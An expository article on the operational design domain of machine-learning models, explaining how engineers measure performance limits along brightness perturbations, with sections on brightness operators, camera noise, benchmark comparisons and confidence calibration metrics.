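# The operational design domain of a machine-learning model and how its limits are measured along an input perturbation such as brightness

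## What an operational design domain means for a trained model

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which engineers have designed a system or model to function. The term began with automated vehicles, where the conditions are mostly road type, weather and time of day. Engineers now also use it for aircraft, ships, trains and farm robots. When the system contains a machine-learning model, some of the conditions are properties of the model's input, so engineers can measure part of the ODD. Brightness is easy to measure because an engineer can darken or brighten a set of test images in steps, run the model on each version and plot how often its output is correct. Given a minimum standard, the engineer can then use the curve to decide what range of brightness to declare.

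### Supervised models and what a test score covers

A supervised model is a function whose parameters are learned from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the correct answer for that input. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes how a cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the label, and how the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model more accurate. The examples used for this adjustment form the training set. Developers hold back others as a test set, because a model can score well on its training examples by doing little more than memorising them.

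In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Testing on different runways matters because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak training material into the evaluation. They counted an image as a failure if the model missed the runway or if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was less than 70% of the area the two boxes jointly cover, which is a strict threshold. The failure rate on the unaltered test images was about 20%.

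They then altered the brightness of the same images at three levels of severity, and the failure rate rose to 28.1%, 45.1% and 60.5%. The runways, labels and model stayed the same.

A test score therefore describes a model under a particular set of conditions. If developers draw the test examples from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive, the score estimates the later error rate. After a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets, accuracy may not fall, but the old score is no longer good evidence that it has held up. A change in brightness is a *covariate* shift, in which the appearance of the input changes while its content stays the same. In a *semantic* shift, the content itself changes, for instance when a new class of object appears. The 20% figure also depends on its test conditions. Dario and colleagues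 left the real footage out of their test, so the figure is not an error rate for real landings.

### From driving automation to aviation

The standard definition comes from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving that the vehicle-engineering body SAE first issued in 2014. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards organisation, reproduces the 2018 wording, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". According to a note, these conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives nearly the same definition, with the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, at no more than 25 mph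 and only in daylight, which is a crude limit on brightness.

Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), each driving automation feature has its own ODD. One car may have a feature for dense motorway traffic and another for a mapped city centre. When the vehicle leaves the ODD, a human must take over the driving as a fallback, or the user or the system must bring the vehicle to a condition of minimal risk. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot demonstrate enough safety inside the conditions, the remedy may be to restrict them further.

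"Designed to function" refers to the manufacturer's intention, so a manufacturer can satisfy the definition by declaring a daylight ODD before anyone has measured how well the camera's model performs when the sun is low.

Aviation adopted the concept and applied it to individual components. EASA's definition, as quoted by Dario and colleagues, covers the conditions under which "a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended", with the same kinds of restriction as in driving. An AI/ML constituent is a bounded group of hardware and software items, at least one of which contains a machine-learning model. It includes the conventional processing before and after the model. The phrase "as intended" is useful for measurement because it presupposes a stated intention to check the results against.

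EASA uses a separate term, the operational domain (OD), for the system as a whole, because a description of conditions at the level of the aircraft is too coarse for people who must collect training data. An OD might mention weather. The constituent's ODD can add parameters that exist only because of a sensor, and EASA's examples are the brightness and contrast of a camera image and the blur that vibration causes. A range in the ODD can be narrower than the corresponding range in the OD if the model performs well enough only in part of it. In exceptional cases it can be wider, to improve the model's performance. EASA also expects developers to characterise an ODD in several rounds and suggests that they could stop once the model meets some of its performance requirements, so measured performance already helps to set the domain's limits.

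### Parameters of the domain and categories of data

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the most detailed account of what such a domain contains. They describe an ODD by its parameters, the admissible range of each and, where relevant, how often the values occur. They sort the parameters into three groups:

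- *Environmental* parameters lie outside the product. Air temperature and wind belong here, and so do brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors.
- *Operational* parameters lie within the system, for example altitude or pitch angle.
- *System health* parameters state which faults the system must tolerate, such as a failed sensor.

Together, the ranges define a region with one dimension per parameter, and the ODD is often only part of that region.

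Their worked example is a model for the take-off phase with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). The constituent's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model itself to sea level and above. The example also contains a realistic mistake, since heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the designers meant to exclude them, a requirement is missing, and this will become apparent in operation.

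Kaakai and colleagues then classify the data that can turn up in operation. Their categories can be applied to brightness, which a tester can change by multiplying every pixel value of an image by a factor *k*. This factor is a perturbation parameter, a number that measures how strongly the tester has changed one property of the input. Each value at which the tester runs the model is a degree, and the degree that leaves the input unchanged, here *k* = 1, is the nominal condition. The take-off examples in the table below come from Kaakai and colleagues and are judged against the model's own ODD. The brightness examples are invented for a daytime camera model with a declared range from *k* = 0.5 to *k* = 1.5.

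| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Brightness example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | *k* = 0.9 |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | *k* = 0.5 in a sharp image |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, within the intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | *k* = 0.5 with the most blur allowed |
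| Infeasible corner case | A combination of limits outside the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no airport has a runway | *k* = 1.5 at the last permitted minute of dusk |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level | *k* = 0.2 |
| Inlier | Bad data that a processing error has placed inside the ODD | 20,000 ft scaled to 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 | An image at *k* = 0.2 that faulty scaling lifts to 0.9 |
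| Novelty | Data inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with a response fit for Mach 0.225 because nobody specified air temperature | *k* = 1 on average, with glare on one half of the frame and deep shadow on the other |

The written definition of a corner case requires *at least one* parameter to be at its limit, which would also include edge cases. Every worked example has two parameters at their limits, and the table follows the examples. A point's category also depends on which domain is used. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but a nominal point for the constituent that contains it, because the constituent's domain extends lower.

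Kaakai and colleagues point out that operational monitoring may fail to detect novel data, since a feature that could reveal them would already be among the ODD's parameters. A sweep of *k* would also miss novel data such as the half-glaring image, because it varies only average brightness. A sweep of one parameter also cannot produce a corner case, which requires a second parameter to reach its limit too.

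### Declared, represented, correct

Dario and colleagues separate three sets of possible inputs that people often treat as a single domain. The first is the ODD projected onto the inputs, which contains all images that comply with the declared conditions. The second is the in-distribution domain, which contains all images that come from the same distribution as the training data. The third is the model scope, which contains all images on which this particular model is correct. Testers can only sample the model scope, because listing it would require the right answer for every possible image.

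Suppose the engineers of a runway detector declare a brightness range from *k* = 0.5 to *k* = 1.5. Their training images run from 0.7 to 1.3, plus a batch of dusk images near 0.3 from a careless download. The three sets can then differ in seven ways.

| Declared? | Represented in training? | Output correct? | Brightness example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | *k* = 1.1: the detector misses a pale runway in pale sand |
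| Yes | No | Yes | *k* = 0.6: darker than the daytime training images, and the detector finds the runway |
| Yes | No | No | *k* = 1.5: the markings wash out and the detector misses the runway |
| No | Yes | Yes | *k* = 0.3: the detector finds the runway, helped by the dusk batch |
| No | Yes | No | *k* = 0.3: the detector misses a runway despite the dusk batch |
| No | No | Yes | *k* = 1.7: the detector still finds a boldly marked runway |
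| No | No | No | *k* = 0.1: the image is almost black and the detector reports nothing |

Dario and colleagues call the dangerous case in the first row an in-distribution error and the one in the third row an out-of-distribution threat. They call the second row generalisation. They class the last four rows as ODD violations, including the two with correct outputs, because such images should never reach the model.

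Their diagram places the in-distribution domain inside the ODD because they reason that developers collect training data to represent an ODD that has already been specified. In their own data, however, only about 64% of the 12,212 available training images lay inside the ODD, and they had to remove the rest.

Their measurements also show the other mismatches. Before each test image reached the model, they checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude fell within the declared landing approach, then whether brightness and three other image statistics fell within the range usual in training. Of the unaltered test images, 12.7% passed both checks and still produced an error. The opposite case, a rejected image that the model handled correctly, was far more common once they had altered the brightness. At the mildest severity, the model handled 71.9% of the images correctly, and the check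 on image statistics rejected about four in five of those. At least at that severity, unfamiliar brightness was a poor guide to whether the model would fail on a given image. At the strongest severity, the check rejected every image, and the model failed on most of them.

The ODD in this experiment includes clear daylight, but the data set has no information on lighting, so the check on declared conditions covered only position and attitude. Every artificially brightened image therefore got the same result as its original. Whether an extremely bright image counts as an ODD violation or an out-of-distribution threat depends on how precisely the ODD defines brightness, and violations of a brightness limit go undetected if nobody can check it.

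One way to reduce the problem is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Experts usually write the ODD early in development, and Christensen, Köster and colleagues argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) that this tends to leave it incomplete for complex surroundings. In their method, each recorded condition *x*ᵢ has a local affinity αᵢ(*x*), a number between 0 and 1 that falls as a new condition *x* gets further from *x*ᵢ. The method combines these as α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*)), so α(*x*) is high if *x* is close to even one recorded condition. A condition belongs to the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. This brings the declared set close to the recorded one, which helps if the same records also supply the training data. The third set is unaffected, because the calculation does not use the model's accuracy.

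### Where acceptable behaviour ends

In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its function "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". According to Stefani (2026), an applicant must demonstrate that the ODD is complete, which means verifying the system across all relevant conditions it might encounter, but the ODD is often only a list. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA's guidelines make the ODD central but offer no further guidance on how to define one.

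For a single parameter such as brightness, an engineer can test where acceptable behaviour ends as the degree moves away from *k* = 1. At any one degree, the model will be right about some images and wrong about others, so the engineer plots a share or an average against the degree, such as accuracy or the mean confidence score (a number the model outputs to indicate how certain a prediction is). This plot is called the response curve. The application determines the required level, which is the lowest acceptable value of the chosen measure.

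A zone is a range of degrees with one status, and a zone edge is the degree where one zone ends and the next begins. The field has no standard definition of "zone". Some authors use two zones, acceptable and unacceptable, which matches the inside-or-outside result that Christensen and colleagues get from their threshold. Others add a degraded zone in between, for conditions in which the model performs worse than it should but is still of some use. The hazard analysis by Kaakai and colleagues gives a reason for this third zone, since it lists underperformance and malfunction as different effects that call for different safeguards.

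A zone edge, where measured behaviour changes status, also differs from an edge case, which lies on the boundary that people have declared. The two coincide only by chance or if someone has set the declared limit from the measurement.

The location of an edge depends heavily on the error rate an operator will tolerate. The runway detector fails on 28.1% of images at the mildest brightness change and 45.1% at the second. With a tolerance of 30%, the acceptable zone would include the mildest change and end somewhere before the second. With a tolerance of 25%, it would end before the mildest change. With a tolerance of 15%, there would be no acceptable zone, because the model already fails more often than that on the unaltered images.

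## Turning brightness into a parameter with degrees

To plot a response curve, a tester needs a function that takes an image and a number and returns an altered image. In *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) write this function as *P*λ(*x*), where *x* is the image and λ is the strength of the change. For a rotation, λ is the angle. Brightness is less straightforward because several functions, such as multiplying every pixel by *k*, make an image lighter or darker, and each has its own parameter.

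### Four brightness operators

The formulas below act on one stored pixel value *v* between 0 and 255. In a colour image, they act on the red, green and blue values separately. The software then rounds the result and clips it, replacing anything above 255 with 255 and anything below 0 with 0. The last two columns give the results for pixel values of 50, 100 and 200.

| Operator | Formula | Unchanged at | Brighter | Darker |
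|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | *v*′ = *kv* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.4: 70, 140, 255 | *k* = 0.6: 30, 60, 120 |
| Addition | *v*′ = *v* + *b* | *b* = 0 | *b* = 40: 90, 140, 240 | *b* = −40: 10, 60, 160 |
| Gamma correction | *v*′ = 255(*v*/255)^γ | γ = 1 | γ = 0.64: 90, 140, 218 | γ = 1.55: 20, 60, 175 |
| Blending with black | *v*′ = λ*v* + (1 − λ) × 0 | λ = 1 | Not possible | λ = 0.6: 30, 60, 120 |

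With these settings, every brightening operator takes the middle pixel to 140 and every darkening operator takes it to 60, but the operators give different values for the other two pixels. Multiplication by 1.4 would take the brightest pixel to 280, which the software clips to 255, while gamma correction takes it only to 218. The brightening operators still give similar three-pixel averages of 155, 157 and 149. A model that fails once a pale surface turns pure white would fail after the multiplication but might work after the other two. A zone edge at "40% brighter" is therefore ambiguous unless the engineer names the operator.

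The fourth operator, which blends the image with black, is a special case of the first. Black has the value 0, so the blend reduces to multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1, which can only darken the image. Xu-Darme and colleagues use this version. Blending with mid-grey instead changes the contrast, and Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) use that formula for the contrast tests in *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*. They also multiply the three colour channels by separate factors to imitate coloured light.

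### Clipping and the two sides of the curve

At *k* = 1.4, every pixel from 182 upwards becomes 255. A cloud at 190 and the sky behind it at 230 both become 255, and dividing by 1.4 afterwards cannot restore the difference because it gives 182 for both. At *k* = 3.5, every pixel from 73 upwards turns white.

Multiplying by a factor below 1 instead makes detail coarser across the whole image, but no region goes blank. At *k* = 0.5, a pixel that was brighter than its neighbour stays brighter or, if the two were almost equal, rounds to the same value. The loss is severe only at very low factors, such as *k* = 0.05, which reduces the 256 possible values to 14.

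The two sides of the nominal condition are therefore asymmetric, and a model that tolerates *k* = 0.5 may fail at *k* = 1.5 for an unrelated reason. Darkening also ends at *k* = 0, while *k* has no natural upper limit. Other operators are asymmetric in different ways. Addition can clip values at either end of the scale. For example, subtracting 40 turns every pixel with a value up to 40 black. Gamma correction keeps all values within the scale, but rounding still merges some of them. At γ = 3, every pixel value up to 31 becomes 0.

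The loss also depends on the image. The same *k* clips much more of a photograph of a snowy runway than one of a wooded valley, because the runway photograph has many more pixels above 182. Darkening a photograph also cannot recover detail that the camera clipped. If the sky is already at 255, *k* = 0.5 turns it a flat grey, whereas a camera with a shorter exposure might have recorded clouds.

### What the operators imitate in a camera

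Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, describe a camera's raw output as *y* = *gx* + *b* + ε, where *x* is the number of electrons released by light in a pixel, *g* is the gain (amplification), *b* is a constant offset called the black level, and ε is noise from the readout circuits. Multiplying pixel values by a constant resembles a change in *g* or in *x*, which falls when the scene is darker or the exposure shorter. Adding a constant resembles a change in *b*, or stray light that spreads evenly over the sensor and washes out the dark areas. Gamma correction has no counterpart in this equation. It resembles a change in the tone curve that the camera applies later, when it turns raw data into an ordinary picture, and it shifts the mid-tones while black and white stay fixed.

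Because of that tone curve, stored pixel values are not proportional to light. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for vision-language models in dark rooms, corrects for this approximately. It scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, raises them to the power 2.2 to approximate the original light, multiplies by 2^(−ΔEV), and raises the result to the power 1/2.2. ΔEV is the drop in exposure in photographic stops, each of which halves the light. Together, these steps give *v*′ = 2^(−ΔEV/2.2)*v*, so the stored pixel values are still multiplied by a constant *k*, but *k* is not the fraction of light that remains. Under this approximation, *k* = 0.5 corresponds to about 22% of the original light, and half the light corresponds to *k* = 0.73. Real tone curves vary, and the pipeline in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) has 200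 different S-shaped ones.

None of the four operators adds the noise that a camera produces in the dark. Light reaches a pixel as discrete photons at random moments, so a pixel that collects few of them gives an erratic reading (shot noise). The camera's circuits add read noise, and slightly different offsets in each row of the sensor cause faint bands. Multiplying a clean daylight photograph by 0.1 also shrinks what little noise it has, so the result is dark and clean. Adding random noise to the finished picture only partly fixes this, because the camera's processing changes the noise in a real dark image in ways that simple random values do not match.

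The operators also leave out exposure control. When the scene darkens, most cameras lengthen the exposure or raise the gain, so the picture that reaches the model may be grainy but not very dark. Pais and colleagues tested a person detector at an average of 3 electrons per pixel. It found nobody when the gain stayed fixed, but kept about two thirds of its daylight score when they raised the gain in proportion to the lost light.

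Each brightness operator applies one formula to the whole frame, so none can reproduce glare or a local shadow. To test for these, an engineer needs a separate operator with parameters such as position and size.

### Relative and absolute degrees

The factor *k* is a relative degree because it describes a change from the photograph's original brightness. A photograph with a mean pixel value of 160 has a mean of 80 at *k* = 0.5. Another photograph, taken at dusk, may already have a mean of 80 at *k* = 1, which falls to 40 at *k* = 0.5. If both are in the test set, accuracy at *k* = 0.5 is an average over images with quite different brightness.

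An absolute degree describes the image itself. The mean pixel value is the simplest choice, but it can mislead when an image has both bright and dark areas. Chen and Chung (2025), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality*, examined how CleanVision, a tool for finding faulty images, scores darkness. CleanVision calculates the brightness of each pixel as √(0.241*R*² + 0.691*G*² + 0.068*B*²) and then takes the 99th percentile, so an image counts as dark only if even its brightest parts are dark. For overexposure it uses the 5th percentile, which Chen and Chung found missed many overexposed images that still contained some dark areas. The 60th and 75th percentiles worked better.

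Pais and colleagues measure brightness as the average number of electrons per pixel inside the box around each person. This is closer to a physical quantity, and it is low for a pedestrian in deep shadow even when the rest of the street is bright.

Absolute values also show when a synthetic test is too mild. *VesperMUSE* (2026) gives mean luminances of 15.49 and 16.08 for two collections of real low-light photographs, but 61.90 for a synthetic one. For a daytime photograph with a mean of 120, *k* = 0.5 gives 60, close to the synthetic collection's mean. The tester would need *k* = 0.13 to reach the real photographs' level of about 16.

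Relative degrees remain useful because they allow a paired comparison, in which the scene and the label stay the same and only the brightness changes. A tester who sweeps *k* can also record the absolute brightness of every altered image, which is a first step towards a limit that someone can check with a light meter.

### Range, spacing and whether a person can still see the object

Equal steps in *k* change brightness by different proportions. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 removes a tenth of the pixel value, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half. Pais and colleagues therefore space their light levels by equal ratios, and Park and colleagues count in stops. Park's five levels, at 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops, correspond to *k* of about 0.53, 0.28, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06. Xu-Darme and colleagues test 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and then every tenth up to 1.0, so most of their levels are near the nominal condition.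 This spacing suits a model that fails after slight darkening but gives little detail about one that fails only in much darker images.

A wide gap between tested degrees leaves the edge of the operational design domain uncertain. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested gamma values of 0.3, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0. A pixel value of 100 becomes 83 at γ = 1.2 and 15 at γ = 3.0, and a model could begin to fail anywhere between the two.

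The endpoints of the range also need a justification. Chen and Chung varied *k* from 0.05 to 3.5, but they altered the training images and retrained the network each time, so they measured how bad lighting impairs learning. For a trained model, testers often stop at the point where a person could no longer label the image. The altered image keeps its original label even if the object has vanished into black or white, and counting the model's answer as an error would then reveal little about the model.

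*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) turns this into a measurement. People label original and altered images, and the method sorts the pairs by a visual-change score from 0 to 1 to find where human performance drops. For recognising cars under altered brightness, the resulting requirements are that the model's accuracy must not decrease for visual changes up to 0.8, and that its answers must stay the same as before the change up to 0.86. Because these limits apply to visual change, the *k* they permit can differ from one photograph to another.

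The limit of human sight is a sensible limit for a requirement, but it poorly predicts where a model will fail. Park and colleagues asked people and OpenAI's GPT-4o questions about indoor scenes. The human score fell from 85.1% in good light to 50.7% at 7.5 stops, while GPT-4o's fell from 75.0% to 66.8%. Software can detect small differences between pixel values that all look black on a screen, though GPT-4o may also have guessed some answers correctly from the wording of the question.

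### Thirty-eight perturbations in a driving test

The broadest comparison of brightness with other perturbations comes from driver assistance. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) searched 2,943 papers in ranked order, stopping when ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 categories of perturbation and removed those that produced invalid driving images, such as rotations that turn the road upside down, which left 32. They later dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, too slow for a live simulation.

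For each perturbation, a few people increased the strength until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This makes "level 3" roughly comparable between blur and brightness, though the comparison depends on their judgement.

They applied the perturbations to two systems. SegFormer assigns every pixel of a street image to a class such as road or vehicle, and they scored it by how much its regions overlapped the true ones. DAVE-2 steers and controls the speed of a simulated car, and they counted how often it completed ten test roads at each of the five levels, in two simulators. Brightness was among the mildest perturbations. SegFormer's average overlap stayed at 0.66, the same as with unaltered images, whereas impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) reduced it to 0.41. DAVE-2 completed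 every road with unaltered images, and with altered brightness it completed 92% of runs in one simulator and 96% in the other. Swapping or inverting the colours reduced success to 24% in the first simulator but only to 82% in the second, so the ranking of perturbations depended on the simulator.

In a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues darkened the simulated world itself by changing the sky and the scene's illumination. On a new and harder set of roads, DAVE-2 succeeded on 64% in normal light and on 21% in each of two night settings, moonlight and starlight. They report 5% for the darkest setting but list only seven failures. Their other percentages fit a total of 14 roads, so seven failures would mean 50% success, and the 5% is probably a misprint. The results can't be compared exactly with the first experiment because the roads were different. But the drop at night was far larger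 than the mild one from altered brightness, which suggests that the brightness operator missed much of what makes a dark scene difficult.

### Does synthetic darkening predict failure in real low light?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared many segmentation models on synthetically altered street images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Across the models, the average score over 15 synthetic corruptions correlated well with the score on the real photographs, at 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, but only 0.270 between synthetic brightness and real night. Knowing which model copes best with synthetic brightness therefore gives little help in choosing one for use at night. This may be partly because the usual implementation of this corruption makes images lighter.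 The result also concerns how models rank against each other, so it does not show whether progressively darkening images would correctly locate the limit of a particular model's operating range.

Pais and colleagues address that question more directly. They paired people in normal light with people of similar size in real low light, darkened the first group to the light level of the second, and ran the same detector on both. They did this three times with 500 pairs. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the people and places the boxes more accurately.

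| Test images | Gain | Sensor noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Unchanged | Not modelled | 0.26 |
| Synthetic | Raised to match | Not modelled | 0.33 |
| Synthetic | Raised to match | Modelled | 0.31 |
| Real low light | Set by the camera | Real | 0.30 |

Darkening the images without changing the gain underestimated the detector's performance. Correcting the gain without adding noise slightly overestimated it, and making both corrections matched the real score to within experimental error. Gain mattered more than noise here, which is a problem for tests that vary only *k*. When the scoring required very precise boxes, the detector still did better on the synthetic images than on the real ones. Pais and colleagues suggest that the people who labelled the real dark photographs may have drawn less accurate boxes.

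Park and colleagues compared synthetic dark images with real ones, using real pairs of the same indoor scene in normal and low light. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the noise in the synthetic images differed from the real noise by 14.8 with plain darkening and by 3.3 with modelled sensor noise. The vision-language models they tested also lost more accuracy when the darkened images contained noise, so a brightness sweep without noise would place the edge of those models' operational design domain at too dark a level.

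The detector with fixed gain stopped finding people at a light level of around 3 electrons per pixel. The test set of real photographs contains no people at lower levels, so Pais and colleagues could not check this failure against it.

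## Measuring confidence at each degree

Once test images exist at every degree, a tester can run the model on them and record whether each prediction is correct and its confidence score. Checking correctness requires a label, but the model outputs a confidence score with every prediction, so confidence can also be measured on unlabelled field recordings. However, as brightness changes, confidence can fall while accuracy stays level, or stay high while accuracy drops sharply.

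### From logits to a mean score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can have any size and sign, so the model passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For *K* classes with logits *h*₁ to *h*_K, the value for class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*h*ᵢ) / (e^(*h*₁) + … + e^(*h*_K))

The predicted class is the one with the highest *p*ᵢ, and that highest value usually serves as the confidence score. For example, a classifier with the classes runway, taxiway and road might produce the logits (3, 1, 0) for an image. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model therefore predicts "runway" with a confidence score of 0.84. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the result, because only the differences between them matter.

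*Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that loses four times as much from a wrong prediction as it gains from a correct one. Such a system should act only on predictions with a confidence score of at least 0.8. This rule works only if a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right.

For a brightness sweep, the tester averages the confidence score over the test set at each degree. With *N* images *x*ᵢ, a perturbation *P*λ of degree λ and a confidence function *c*, the mean is (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*P*λ(*x*ᵢ)). Xu-Darme and colleagues calculate this mean for each strength of perturbation. The formula uses no labels, so the mean does not directly measure accuracy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between the two. A ten-class image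 classifier whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps was right on 79.3% of the images, with a mean confidence score of 0.255.

A confidence score belongs to one prediction on one image, whereas a confidence interval describes how far a measured accuracy might move with a different sample of images. *MultiDentNet* (Abdian, Javidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system for screening photographs of the mouth had an accuracy of 95.7% on 141 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.2% to 98.6%. A larger test set would narrow that interval but would not change the confidence score of any prediction.

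A detector such as the runway detector gives a confidence score only to the boxes it reports, so a missed runway has no score. If darkening makes the detector miss the faintest runways first, the mean score over the remaining boxes can rise as the detector gets worse. Counting each missed runway as a score of 0 avoids this, but it requires labels.

### Calibration error, Brier score and log loss

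A model is well calibrated if, among all the predictions with a score near 0.8, about 80% are correct, and likewise for every other score. The usual way to measure this is to sort the predictions into bins by score and compare the mean score in each bin with the accuracy there. If bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *N* predictions, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) |accₘ − confₘ|

Kalita and Singh use 15 bins of equal width. Without bins, errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a score of 0.9 and 80% of those are correct, while the other half have a score of 0.6 and 70% are correct. The mean score and the accuracy are both 0.75, but the calibration error is 0.1.

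The Brier score needs no bins. Li and colleagues compute it as the mean of (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)², where *c*ᵢ is the confidence score and *z*ᵢ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Other versions add up squared errors over all the classes, so two published Brier scores may not be comparable.

Log loss is the mean of −ln *p*, where *p* is the softmax value of the true class. The image with logits (3, 1, 0) has a log loss of 0.17 if it shows a runway and 2.17 if it shows a taxiway. A single image can add at most 1 to the sum that is averaged to give the Brier score, but its log loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the mean. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) points out that log loss measures a mixture of the model's performance and the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

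The same is true of the Brier score, and a standard decomposition shows how:

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*)(accₘ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

The three-term decomposition of the Brier score holds exactly if all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence score. The first term is the calibration error with squares in place of absolute values. The second, called resolution, lowers the Brier score when the confidence scores separate predictions likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. The third depends only on overall accuracy, so above 50% accuracy it rises whenever the model makes more mistakes, even if calibration is perfect.

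A model that gave every prediction the same confidence score, equal to its accuracy, would have a Brier score of acc(1 − acc). If the measured Brier score is higher, the model's individual scores predict correctness less well than that constant would.

### What happens to the logits when the pixels are halved

Consider a network whose layers do only two things: multiply their input by learned weights, and replace negative results with 0. The second operation is called ReLU. The network adds no constants (biases) and normalises nothing. Multiplying every pixel by a positive factor *k* then multiplies the output of the first layer by *k*, because ReLU keeps the same values and discards the same ones as before. This carries through every later layer, and the logits come out multiplied by *k* too. For the image above:

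| Factor *k* | Logits | Confidence score | Log loss if the image shows a runway | Log loss if it shows a taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 (no clipping) | 6, 2, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The predicted class is "runway" in every row, because multiplying the logits by a positive number cannot change which one is largest. The network's accuracy is therefore the same at every *k* above 0, apart from rounding. Its mean confidence score falls towards 1/3 as the image darkens and rises towards 1 as it brightens. Doubling the pixel values raises the score from 0.84 to 0.98 without adding any information about what is in the picture. If the network is right on 84% of the images that give these logits, it is perfectly calibrated for them at *k* = 1, underconfident at *k* = 0.5 and overconfident at *k* = 2.

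Real networks differ from this case in several ways. Most have biases, which stay the same as the image darkens and so make up a growing share of the logits. Suppose only the last layer has them, and the logits (3, 1, 0) are the sum of (4, 0.5, 0) from the image and (−1, 0.5, 0) from the biases. At *k* = 0.5 the logits are (1, 0.75, 0), and the model still predicts "runway", with a score of 0.47. Below *k* = 0.43 the prediction changes to "taxiway". The score is lowest at that point, at 0.40, and then rises to 0.55 when the image is completely black, whatever the original image showed.

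Abdian and colleagues' software normalises each red value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by subtracting 0.485 and dividing by 0.229, so black enters the network as about −2.12, and halving a pixel's value does not halve the input. Some networks also rescale their internal values separately for each image, which can cancel part of a change in brightness. Clipping in bright images can also lower accuracy.

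### Mean confidence as the image darkens

In practice, the score does tend to fall as images get darker. Xu-Darme and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, on three separate collections, which covered 101 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species and 196 car models. They calculated the mean confidence score at each of their eight brightness levels and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the means with the order of the levels. A value of 1 means the mean score rises at every step from the darkest images to the unaltered ones.

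The correlation was 1.00 for birds and cars and 0.98 for objects. A second network, VGG19, also reached 0.98 on birds. With eight levels and no ties, 0.98 means that two neighbouring levels are swapped and the rest are in order.

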